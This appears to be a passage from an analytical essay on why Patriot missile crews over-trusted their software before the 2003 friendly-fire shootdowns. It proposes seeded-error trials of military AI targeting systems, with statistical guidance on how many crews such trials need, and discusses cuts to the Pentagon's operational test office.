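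The specialists' methods help explain this. They checked controls, displays and symbols against a military standard, and they interviewed and surveyed experienced users for their opinions. This works well for finding a badly placed switch but poorly for finding over-reliance, because operators who wrongly trust a system won't report their trust as a problem. The Army had also divided MANPRINT into separate fields, such as training, safety and the design of controls. More automation called for different training, but that connection belonged to no single field, so no one had the job of examining it.

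The Army had a review devoted to the human side of its equipment, and that review still missed much of what, according to the gap argument, red teams miss. Adding human-factors experts to a red team may therefore help less than hoped if they use the same questionnaires.

The fourth premise is false as stated, but a narrower version holds. Testers knew that the software made classification errors, but a different group trained the crews. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, and according to Hawley, nobody ever tested whether they could.

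Hawley's criticism is more believable because he was judging his own profession and mostly writes "we". But he read the old documents with the shootdowns in mind, and hindsight can make a minor remark in a test report look like a warning. He says he tried to allow for this, but outsiders can't check how well he succeeded without reading the same documents.

### Missed, or seen and left alone

People who say that reviewers "missed" the causes of the shootdowns are combining several problems with different histories.

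| Problem in 2003 | What people knew before the war | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The software could mistake aircraft for missiles | Operational testers had found this | Someone with the power to insist on a correction, or at least a warning to crews |
| Mode 4 identification performed poorly | Many training exercises had shown it | Money and support for a repair |
| Screens showed missiles that didn't exist | A battery in Jordan had seen them, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines | Faster reporting between units |
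| Crews were supervising a system they had trained to operate | Hawley had warned of this in 1992, but the official assessments didn't discuss it | Reviewers who knew what to look for |
| Crews might not catch the software's mistakes | Nobody had tested it | A trial of crew and software together |

Only the last two rows are clear cases of reviewers missing something, and a new kind of test could help with both. In the first two, the evidence already existed but the Army was not acting on it, so another red team would only have added one more report.

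Engineers tried to reduce the classification errors through software upgrades and kept looking for technical solutions, including more AI. But the Army did not take the easier step of warning the crews.

Red teams are no better protected against this than testers are. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's missile defence organisation set up a programme in which small groups of young engineers, without classified information, designed ways to defeat American missile defences. They built many of their devices and demonstrated several in flight. After more than a dozen projects, the Defense Science Board couldn't tell whether the programme had made much difference to missile defence.

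### The PDB-6 trial

After 2003 everyone in the Patriot community knew or should have known about the faults that the war had exposed, so what the Army did next is a fair test of whether lack of knowledge was the main obstacle. Its engineers wrote a new software package, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of those faults. A unit prepared for its trial from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The Army also used the trial to test a larger command post, similar to an Aegis warship's, because it had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves.

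Hawley's team took part as the human-factors evaluators. He reports that the crews again shot down friendly aircraft, this time in simulation, and that the conditions behind such mistakes were still "all-too-frequent". The system lost or mismatched tracks, and network links failed, much as in Iraq. He gives no count, so we can't tell whether the new software helped.

The trial was a poor experiment. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance, so nobody could separate the software's faults from the crew's inexperience. The organisers also rewrote many events to suit what the crew could manage. DOT&E noted in its 2006 report that only one simulator was available, too few for a robust test of a whole battalion. The Army planned to have two for a trial in 2008 and to use them to load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly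 aircraft. The PDB-6 trial couldn't properly reproduce a sky full of friendly aircraft, the condition that had mattered most in 2003, but the errors appeared anyway.

The evaluators then came under what Hawley calls "enormous pressure" to support releasing the software on the promise of later fixes. The Army's formal request for release mostly left out the human problems. Yet the Army's evaluation centre had concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the training standard provided, and DOT&E reported the same of some Patriot operations. The two findings probably draw on the same trial data, but they show that the problem had reached official reports at two levels.

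The trial of the next major package, PDB-7, ran from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E. In 2017, after the trial of PDB-8, DOT&E reported that training was still inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had been in the trials of PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7. A year later DOT&E reported "long-standing shortfalls" in training and new problems in how the system fitted its operators. The test data nevertheless supported fielding the software.

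The decision to field PDB-8 may have been right. DOT&E found it at least as effective as the previous version, and holding it back would have left crews with older software and the same training. But a known weakness can persist through any number of reviews if each new version only has to be as good as the last.

Hawley's explanation for this is bureaucratic, and convincing. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the programme manager must produce what the Army calls a "get well" plan before the equipment can go to units, and the evaluator monitors its progress. When a test exposes a fault in training, the finding goes to other commands. The Army's evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from them, and they didn't have to formally acknowledge the problem. Owners of a computer network must similarly plan corrections after a cyber red team's visit, and that requirement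 also works best for faults in equipment. A tester or red team that discovers that operators over-trust a system will have trouble finding anyone who is obliged to respond.

The Army began to improve how it trained Patriot crews and prepared units for later trials, and Hawley credits this to the work that followed the shootdowns. But ten years of repeated findings from DOT&E suggest that the changes didn't go far enough.

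### No red team on record

No public record shows that either kind of red team examined Patriot before 2003. If both had, and had reported nothing about its crews, Patriot would be strong evidence for the gap argument.

In September 2003, five months after the second shootdown, the Defense Science Board published a survey of red teams that describes nearly two decades of red teaming in the missile defence programme. Some teams worked out what decoys and other countermeasures an enemy might build. Others studied American systems for weaknesses to exploit, though the board thought this kind had been hard to sustain. None of the teams in the survey examined Patriot crews or the risk to friendly aircraft. Patriot appears in the survey only because Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had analysed its interceptions in the 1991 Gulf War. The board counted his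 analysis as "free red teaming" from outside.

The Defense Science Board's later review of Patriot suggests the same. Its published summary lists the briefings its task force received from the Army, the Air Force, Raytheon and many others, and none of the titles mentions a red team. William Delaney of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory served on the board's red-teaming task force and then co-chaired the one on Patriot. If a red team had studied the system's crews, he would probably have heard of it, but the summary neither mentions such a study nor recommends one.

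This is weak evidence that no red team looked, because the full Patriot report is classified and red teams rarely publish. It also doesn't show what a red team would have found. A good plan-focused team might have asked what would happen if Iraq fired few missiles while many friendly aircraft were flying. A good system-focused team might have tried to get the system to classify an aircraft as a missile. Patriot therefore illustrates the gap but doesn't prove that it exists. Proof would require a system that both kinds of team had examined competently, whose operators weren't covered in either team's reports and later failed in one of these ways. No such case seems to be public.

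In its 2003 survey, the board wanted more red teams partly to guard against complacency after military success, which fairly describes what had happened to Patriot units after 1991. It proposed new teams for nuclear weapons, elusive targets and several other subjects, but not for friendly fire, even though Patriot had killed three allied airmen earlier that year. This suggests that experts who knew red teaming well didn't think of it as a tool for dealing with friendly fire.

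### How the military buys its software

In *Machine Failing*, Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in the way the Pentagon acquires software. He contrasts his view with two older theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to recover from a mistake. According to high reliability theory, a good organisation with experienced operators can prevent them. Ding objects that both theories begin their analysis once the system is in service. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that matter for safety are made while designers are still settling the concept.

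Ding argues that the waterfall model, the fixed sequence in which Raytheon developed Patriot's software, makes accidents more likely in three ways. Engineers produce awkward controls, such as an early Patriot interface that Hawley remembers as so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Developers don't learn how people will use the system. Soldiers try the software only near the end, when correcting the faults they find costs too much.

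His best illustration is a different Patriot disaster. In February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery failed to intercept it because of a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The fault was in the code, but it was deadly because of this mistaken belief about the users, which anyone could have corrected by asking a crew how often they restarted the computer.

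Ding's theory explains well why classification errors stayed in Patriot's software for years after testers found them. It explains less well why nobody told the crews, since adding a paragraph to a training manual requires no redesign and costs almost nothing. Hawley's account of who had authority over training explains that failure better, and the two explanations are compatible.

Ding presents Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software factory, as an example of a better way of working. Its programmers release small changes often and stay in contact with users. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the number of flights overloaded its planning tool, and the team made several fixes within 12 hours with help from users. The United States and its allies and partners flew out more than 120,000 people over the whole operation. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that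 a failure would have had different consequences from those in his other cases.

Users complain at once when a planning tool stops loading, but a crew that believes a wrong classification doesn't know there is an error to report. Closer contact between soldiers and programmers should therefore do more to fix clumsy screens than to reduce over-reliance, unless somebody deliberately looks for over-reliance.

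A red team could be that somebody, if it started early enough. The Defense Science Board complained that organisations too often call in red teams after major problems have arisen or most of the money has been spent, and Majumdar and colleagues want theirs to begin before anyone has decided to build the system. Raytheon won the contract to modernise Patriot's software in 1985. A red team that had asked then how an operator would recognise a misclassified aircraft might have changed the design. By early 2003 it was too late to change the design. A red team could still have got a warning to the crews, but only if it had seen the old test reports and a commander willing to change the orders had listened to it.

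## Testing the operator and the machine together

Before the 2003 war, nobody tested whether Patriot crews could catch their computer's mistakes. To do so, testers would have had ordinary soldiers use the working system, inserted some false classifications, and counted how many the soldiers believed. Wrong outputs inserted deliberately like this are called seeded errors. Such a trial is fairly easy to run, but its results are harder to interpret because people who expect mistakes look for them.

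### A trial in a targeting cell

Suppose an army has a model that searches drone video for mobile rocket launchers and wants to know how officers will use it. The testers choose targeting officers who have finished the normal course, not the manufacturer's demonstrators or people who helped design the screens. The officers work full shifts, including nights, with the version of the software that units will receive. The testers use recorded or simulated video, so they know what each vehicle is and nobody can fire a real shot.

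Working conditions matter as much as the software. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs for the US Air Force, describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons its developers discovered only in the field.

The mix of vehicles in the video should match the expected war, since the base rate determines how many alarms are real. Planners can be wrong about the war, as the Army was about Iraq, so some shifts should have a different mix. Recommendations should arrive at the pace the plan assumes, and much faster for at least one hour.

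The testers then insert two kinds of error. In one, the software recommends a strike on something harmless, such as a timber lorry. In the other, a launcher drives through the picture and the software shows no alert. Mistakes the model made in earlier technical tests work better than invented ones, because they resemble the errors officers will meet in service. The officers know the model's published error rate, as they would in a real headquarters, but not when the errors will come.

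A second group of officers should watch the same video without the software. If they recognise the lorry and the officers with the software don't, the software has changed how people watch the video. If neither group recognises it, watching more carefully won't help, and the engineers need to improve the model or the video quality.

The testers also break communications and force handoffs. Halfway through one shift, they cut the link to the office that tracks civilian traffic. In another, they switch the model off without notice, so the officers have to search the video themselves. At a change of shift, the outgoing officer knows that loggers are using a road beside the wood, and the testers see whether the incoming officer finds out. For disruptions like these, the National Academies point to a method that uses a simulator to measure how people and machines behave before, during and after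 a disturbance. They also found little guidance on testing people with AI in situations the AI can't handle, when a handoff is most likely.

### What to count

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well officers use advice. Suppose an officer sees 200 recommendations, of which 190 are right and 10 are errors planted for the test. An officer who accepts all 200 without checking any is right 95 per cent of the time. A colleague who catches 8 of the 10 errors but also rejects 19 good recommendations scores lower, at 89.5 per cent.

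Testers therefore need several measures, each with its own denominator.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Commission rate | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations shown | Dividing by all recommendations, which makes the rate look tiny |
| Omission rate | Events that both software and crew missed ÷ events that the software missed | Examining only the events that produced an alert |
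| Correct advice rejected | Correct recommendations rejected ÷ correct recommendations shown | Leaving this out, so that a crew that rejects everything looks perfect |
| Time to detect an error | Time from when the evidence becomes available to the crew's first correction | Averaging only the crews that noticed |
| Recovery after takeover | Time from the handoff until the crew performs as well as one that had worked manually throughout | Stopping the clock when somebody touches the controls |

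The officer who accepted everything has a commission rate of 100 per cent and rejected no correct advice. The colleague has a commission rate of 20 per cent and rejected 10 per cent of correct advice. The colleague prevented eight wrong strikes but also prevented 19 correct ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong strike does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a missed correct one. A commander should settle that ratio before the trial, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose one that makes the system pass.

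Average detection times can also mislead, because they leave out crews that never notice the error. If three crews notice it after 20, 25 and 30 seconds and two never do, the average is 25 seconds. The share of crews that noticed before the deadline, three out of five, is much more useful.

Testers can also check the software's log to see whether an officer opened the video before accepting a recommendation. Without the log, they can't tell whether an officer who made the right decision had looked at the video or made a lucky guess.

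### How many trials are enough

Suppose crews face 300 seeded errors and catch every one. Their true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5 per cent. For 300 trials without a failure it is 0.99 per cent, so the testers can be fairly confident that crews miss no more than about one error in 100. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives a quick approximation of the limit, which is about 10 per cent for 30 trials and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

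The calculation assumes that the result of one trial is no guide to the next. That is wrong when the same crew takes part repeatedly, because a careful crew that catches one error will probably catch the others. Statisticians can make a rough correction:

equivalent independent trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where m is the number of trials per crew and r is how closely results from one crew resemble each other, from 0 (no more than results from different crews) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that r is 0.2, an invented but plausible value, and that crews catch all 300 seeded errors.

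| Crews | Seeded errors per crew | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 10 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 1 | 300 | 5 | 45.5% |

The figures are rough, because the correction is less reliable for rare events and r can't be estimated from a trial without failures. But testers learn far more from a new crew than from another trial with the same one, and crews are scarce. If 60 Patriot units, about as many as served in the 2003 war, each supplied one crew and every crew caught its one seeded error, the upper limit would still be nearly 5 per cent.

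A small trial can show that failures are common, but showing that they are rare takes a large one. If crews accept one wrong recommendation in five, a trial that gives ten crews one seeded error each has an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. If 12 out of 30 crews fail, the true rate probably lies between 23 and 59 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough for a commander to know that something is wrong. The students in Skitka's 1999 experiment followed 65 per cent of wrong prompts, and a problem of that size would appear in almost any competent trial.

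Testing a remedy usually takes more crews than finding the problem. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new screen has cut the commission rate from 40 to 20 per cent, testers need about 80 crews on each screen. For a cut from 8 to 4 per cent, they need about 550 on each.

### Crews that expect errors

The testers could fit 300 seeded errors into a few days by making every second recommendation wrong. The officers would notice within hours and start checking everything, so the trial would measure how people use a machine they know is bad.

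Research on visual search suggests that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Targeting officers who look for a model's mistakes are doing a different task, but a trial in which the model makes many mistakes will probably make them seem more careful than they would be in operations where mistakes are rare.

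Rare errors make the trial much longer. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong and an officer handles 30 per shift. The officer meets an error about once every three shifts, and collecting 300 errors takes 1,000 shifts. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, collecting the same number takes 10,000 shifts.

Giving each crew only a few errors makes the errors more surprising and the results more independent. Fifty officers could complete the 1,000 shifts in about a month, at 20 shifts each, and each officer would face about six errors. If they caught all of them, the upper limit would be about 2 per cent under the same assumption about r. A programme office is unlikely to pay for a special trial of that length, but units already spend months in training and exercises, and testers could seed errors into those.

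Airports use a similar test, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that it was a test. Doing this on a live weapon would be dangerous, because somebody might act on a fake target or dismiss a real alarm as another test. Exercises and simulators are safer, though crews are more alert to tricks there.

Testers can also vary the error rate between crews, giving some one wrong recommendation in 5, others one in 20 and a few one in 100. If crews miss a larger share of the errors when errors are rarer, a trial with frequent errors understates the problem, and the testers can estimate roughly by how much. They would still have to extrapolate to error rates below one in 100.

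Because of these limits, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If crews accept many wrong recommendations even when errors are frequent, the system has a serious problem. Catching nearly all of the errors in a test is much weaker evidence that crews would catch them on an ordinary night in the second month of a war.

### The Tornado loss as a control problem

Testers also have to choose which situations to stage. They can do this by analyzing a past accident with the methods of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In her account, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can occur even if no component breaks. Each controller, whether a person, a computer or a headquarters, gives instructions, receives feedback and acts on a model of what it controls, and accidents often happen when that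 model is wrong.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, applied this approach to the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in Kuwait. The nine-step analysis starts with the hazards and the rules that should prevent them, such as "Friendly aircraft must be properly identified as friendly." The analyst then draws the chain of command as a set of controllers, lists the events, and works upwards from the aircraft and the battery, asking at each level what people knew and why their actions made sense to them. The last steps cover communication, changes that raised the risk over time, and recommendations.

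The Tornado's crew believed their transponder was working, and the Patriot crew believed the encrypted Mode 4 signal was enough to identify a friendly aircraft. Both beliefs were reasonable, and either crew might have acted differently if its belief had been correct.

McCarthy also found failures outside the battery. Battalion headquarters could have told the battery over the radio relay to narrow its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and the crew could have entered the new criteria by hand. The RAF's ground crew had tested only Mode 4 before take-off. An RAF missile unit normally checked that departing aircraft replied, but it reported no fault in the Tornado, and it is unclear whether it had queried the aircraft. The land and air headquarters had liaison staff to coordinate their plans, yet the landing procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were.

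Commanders had also knowingly let the battery operate without its data link because the troops at Camp Doha needed protection before the equipment arrived. The aircraft's safety then depended on a single transponder, although nobody had decided that it should.

This explains how so many people could act sensibly and still produce a shootdown better than a list of contributory factors does. But McCarthy relied on the published British and American summaries, so some of the reasons for decisions at the higher levels are guesses. The thesis doesn't rank its recommendations by how much each would have reduced the risk. One of them is to train crews to recognise and override a wrong classification, but the thesis gives no evidence that a crew could do so in the minute or less available.

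A trial could supply that evidence. Crews at a simulated battery would face a friendly aircraft descending steeply with a dead transponder. Some crews would have no data link and no Mode 1 codes. Others would face the same conditions with one safeguard added, such as the link, the codes or narrower criteria. Comparing the groups would show which safeguard prevented the most mistaken launches.

Engineers can also use a version of Leveson's approach on a system that has not yet had an accident. An analyst could draw the same kind of diagram for a new targeting system and ask what each person would wrongly believe if a link failed. The answers would help testers design seeded errors and handoffs.

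### What the rules require

Operational testing is the natural place to test crew and software together. Developmental testing comes earlier and gives engineers feedback on a design, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, provides for much of what a joint test of operator and machine needs. It requires test plans to include a strategy for evaluating how people and machines work together and to use simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. Testers must examine how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. They must also have test data that the developers never see and that allows for erroneous inputs.

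However, the manual doesn't call for seeded errors, specify how many crews a test needs or limit how often operators may accept wrong advice. A tester could probably satisfy it with the kind of questionnaire that failed to reveal over-reliance on Patriot. Evaluating the model alone would not fill the gap. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that technical measures of a system's performance may not match how it performs in operations.

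The manual was still current in July 2026, when *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's online list of manuals, showed it with its original date of 9 December 2024 and no amendments. It therefore still excluded generative AI, and by then officers were using language models in a war without test procedures designed for such models.

Allied rules are similarly general. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for shared arrangements for testing AI across the alliance. Neither appears to require seeded errors or set a limit on over-reliance. By contrast, after the Tornado loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a specific check after every take-off to confirm that the aircraft's transponder was replying.

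### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to reduce its staff and drop any work the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30.

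The table of posts by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 before the cuts, probably because it leaves out some staff. The table's total fell to 30 in June 2025 and rose to 45 by January 2026. The cyber group lost five of its ten posts and regained four. The land warfare group fell from 19 posts to 4 and regained one.

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route for fielding weapons.

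The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months after work stopped on a support contract. People who have lost colleagues may overstate the damage. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault because of the cuts, but if a smaller office misses a fault, it may take years for anyone to find out.

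Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reported that former officials thought the cuts could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, doubted 30 people could do everything the law required.

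Congress then required the Pentagon to request enough money for the testing office to carry out its duties. In August 2026 two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, complained in a letter that the Pentagon was not doing so. In the same letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they said the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. Terrill (2026) also reported the removal in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The public had learned from those reports that Patriot training was still inadequate years after the shootdowns.

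The Pentagon is also short of specialist AI staff. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended action on the staff shortage.

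The department has since renamed its central AI organisation the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople declined in November to confirm who directs the Maven targeting system. People inside the department may know who does, but outsiders can't tell who would have to respond if a test showed that officers accept Maven's recommendations too readily.

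### Who should run the trial

Operational testers are the obvious candidates. They already work with typical users, and the law requires DOT&E to approve the operational test plans of major programmes. Their record on Patriot is fairly good, since they found its classification errors and repeatedly reported poor training. Their main weakness is that they tend to get involved late. GAO's 2025 audit found that the rules for the acquisition routes that receive most of the money largely failed to involve testers early. GAO made 13 recommendations on testing policy, of which the department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, the department had carried out none of them by August 2026.

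Human-factors specialists know more about how people over-rely on machines, and would be better at designing seeded errors and measuring how operators respond to them. But expertise was not enough on Patriot, where the Army's specialists missed much of the problem before the war, and those who reported it after the PDB-6 trial came under pressure to support the software's release.

A mixed red team would combine people who challenge plans, people who attack systems, a psychologist and a recent operator. The psychologist would turn the others' awkward questions and misleading inputs into a trial, and the operator would point out where it was unrealistic. The National Academies recommend a similar mix of computer science, human factors, social science and systems engineering for research on people working with AI. There seems to be no public record of such a military red team running a seeded-error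 trial.

Giving the team authority to delay fielding would make its findings harder to ignore. It would also give programme managers a reason to withhold information from the team, and the service a reason to appoint agreeable members. This authority is risky during a war, because the team would be held responsible for approving a bad system but not for the deaths of soldiers while a good one was delayed.

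A narrower power would probably work better. The system would not go to units until the programme manager and the command in charge of training had both answered the team's findings in writing, and a named commander had accepted any remaining risk. This would prevent findings about training from going unanswered, as they did on Patriot. Operational testers could still run the trial using scenarios designed by the mixed team, which would avoid building a separate test organisation while the existing one is short of staff.

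### Cost, realism and speed

The crews and time required are a strong objection to any trial meant to prove that failures are very rare. Few armed forces could spare 300 crews, and a trial in which errors are rare would occupy them for weeks. The objection is much weaker for a trial with 30 crews, which could find the large failure rates that experiments have often produced. Testers can reduce the burden further by using exercises that units have already planned. Trials this small will miss some moderate problems, though, so a commander should not treat a clean result as proof of safety.

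No simulator reproduces the fear of an incoming missile, and crews in a trial know they are being watched. They probably check the machine more carefully as a result, so a trial is more likely to understate over-reliance than to exaggerate it. A trial can still exaggerate over-reliance if the crews are poorly prepared, which made the PDB-6 results hard to interpret. A simulator may also fail to produce the error that matters, as Patriot's trainer could not produce false missile tracks in 2003. In that case, testers should fix the simulator before drawing any conclusion from the crews' success.

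The hardest objection to answer is that testing the operator and the machine together takes too long. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to field weapons faster and to reduce test oversight. A targeting model may change every few weeks, which leaves no time for a month-long trial before each update. Delaying an update also leaves troops with older software that may be worse.

Not every update needs a full trial. A small correction could go out after technical checks and a short session in which a few crews face a standard set of seeded errors. A change to what officers see, or to the kinds of mistake the model makes, would justify a larger trial. The Department of Defense already requires programme managers to set criteria for retesting a system after fielding, and those criteria could include this distinction.

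If a commander can't wait even for the short session, the testers can still send crews pictures of the mistakes the model has already made. An officer who has seen a timber lorry labelled as a launcher has at least some reason to open the video when the model next labels something a launcher.
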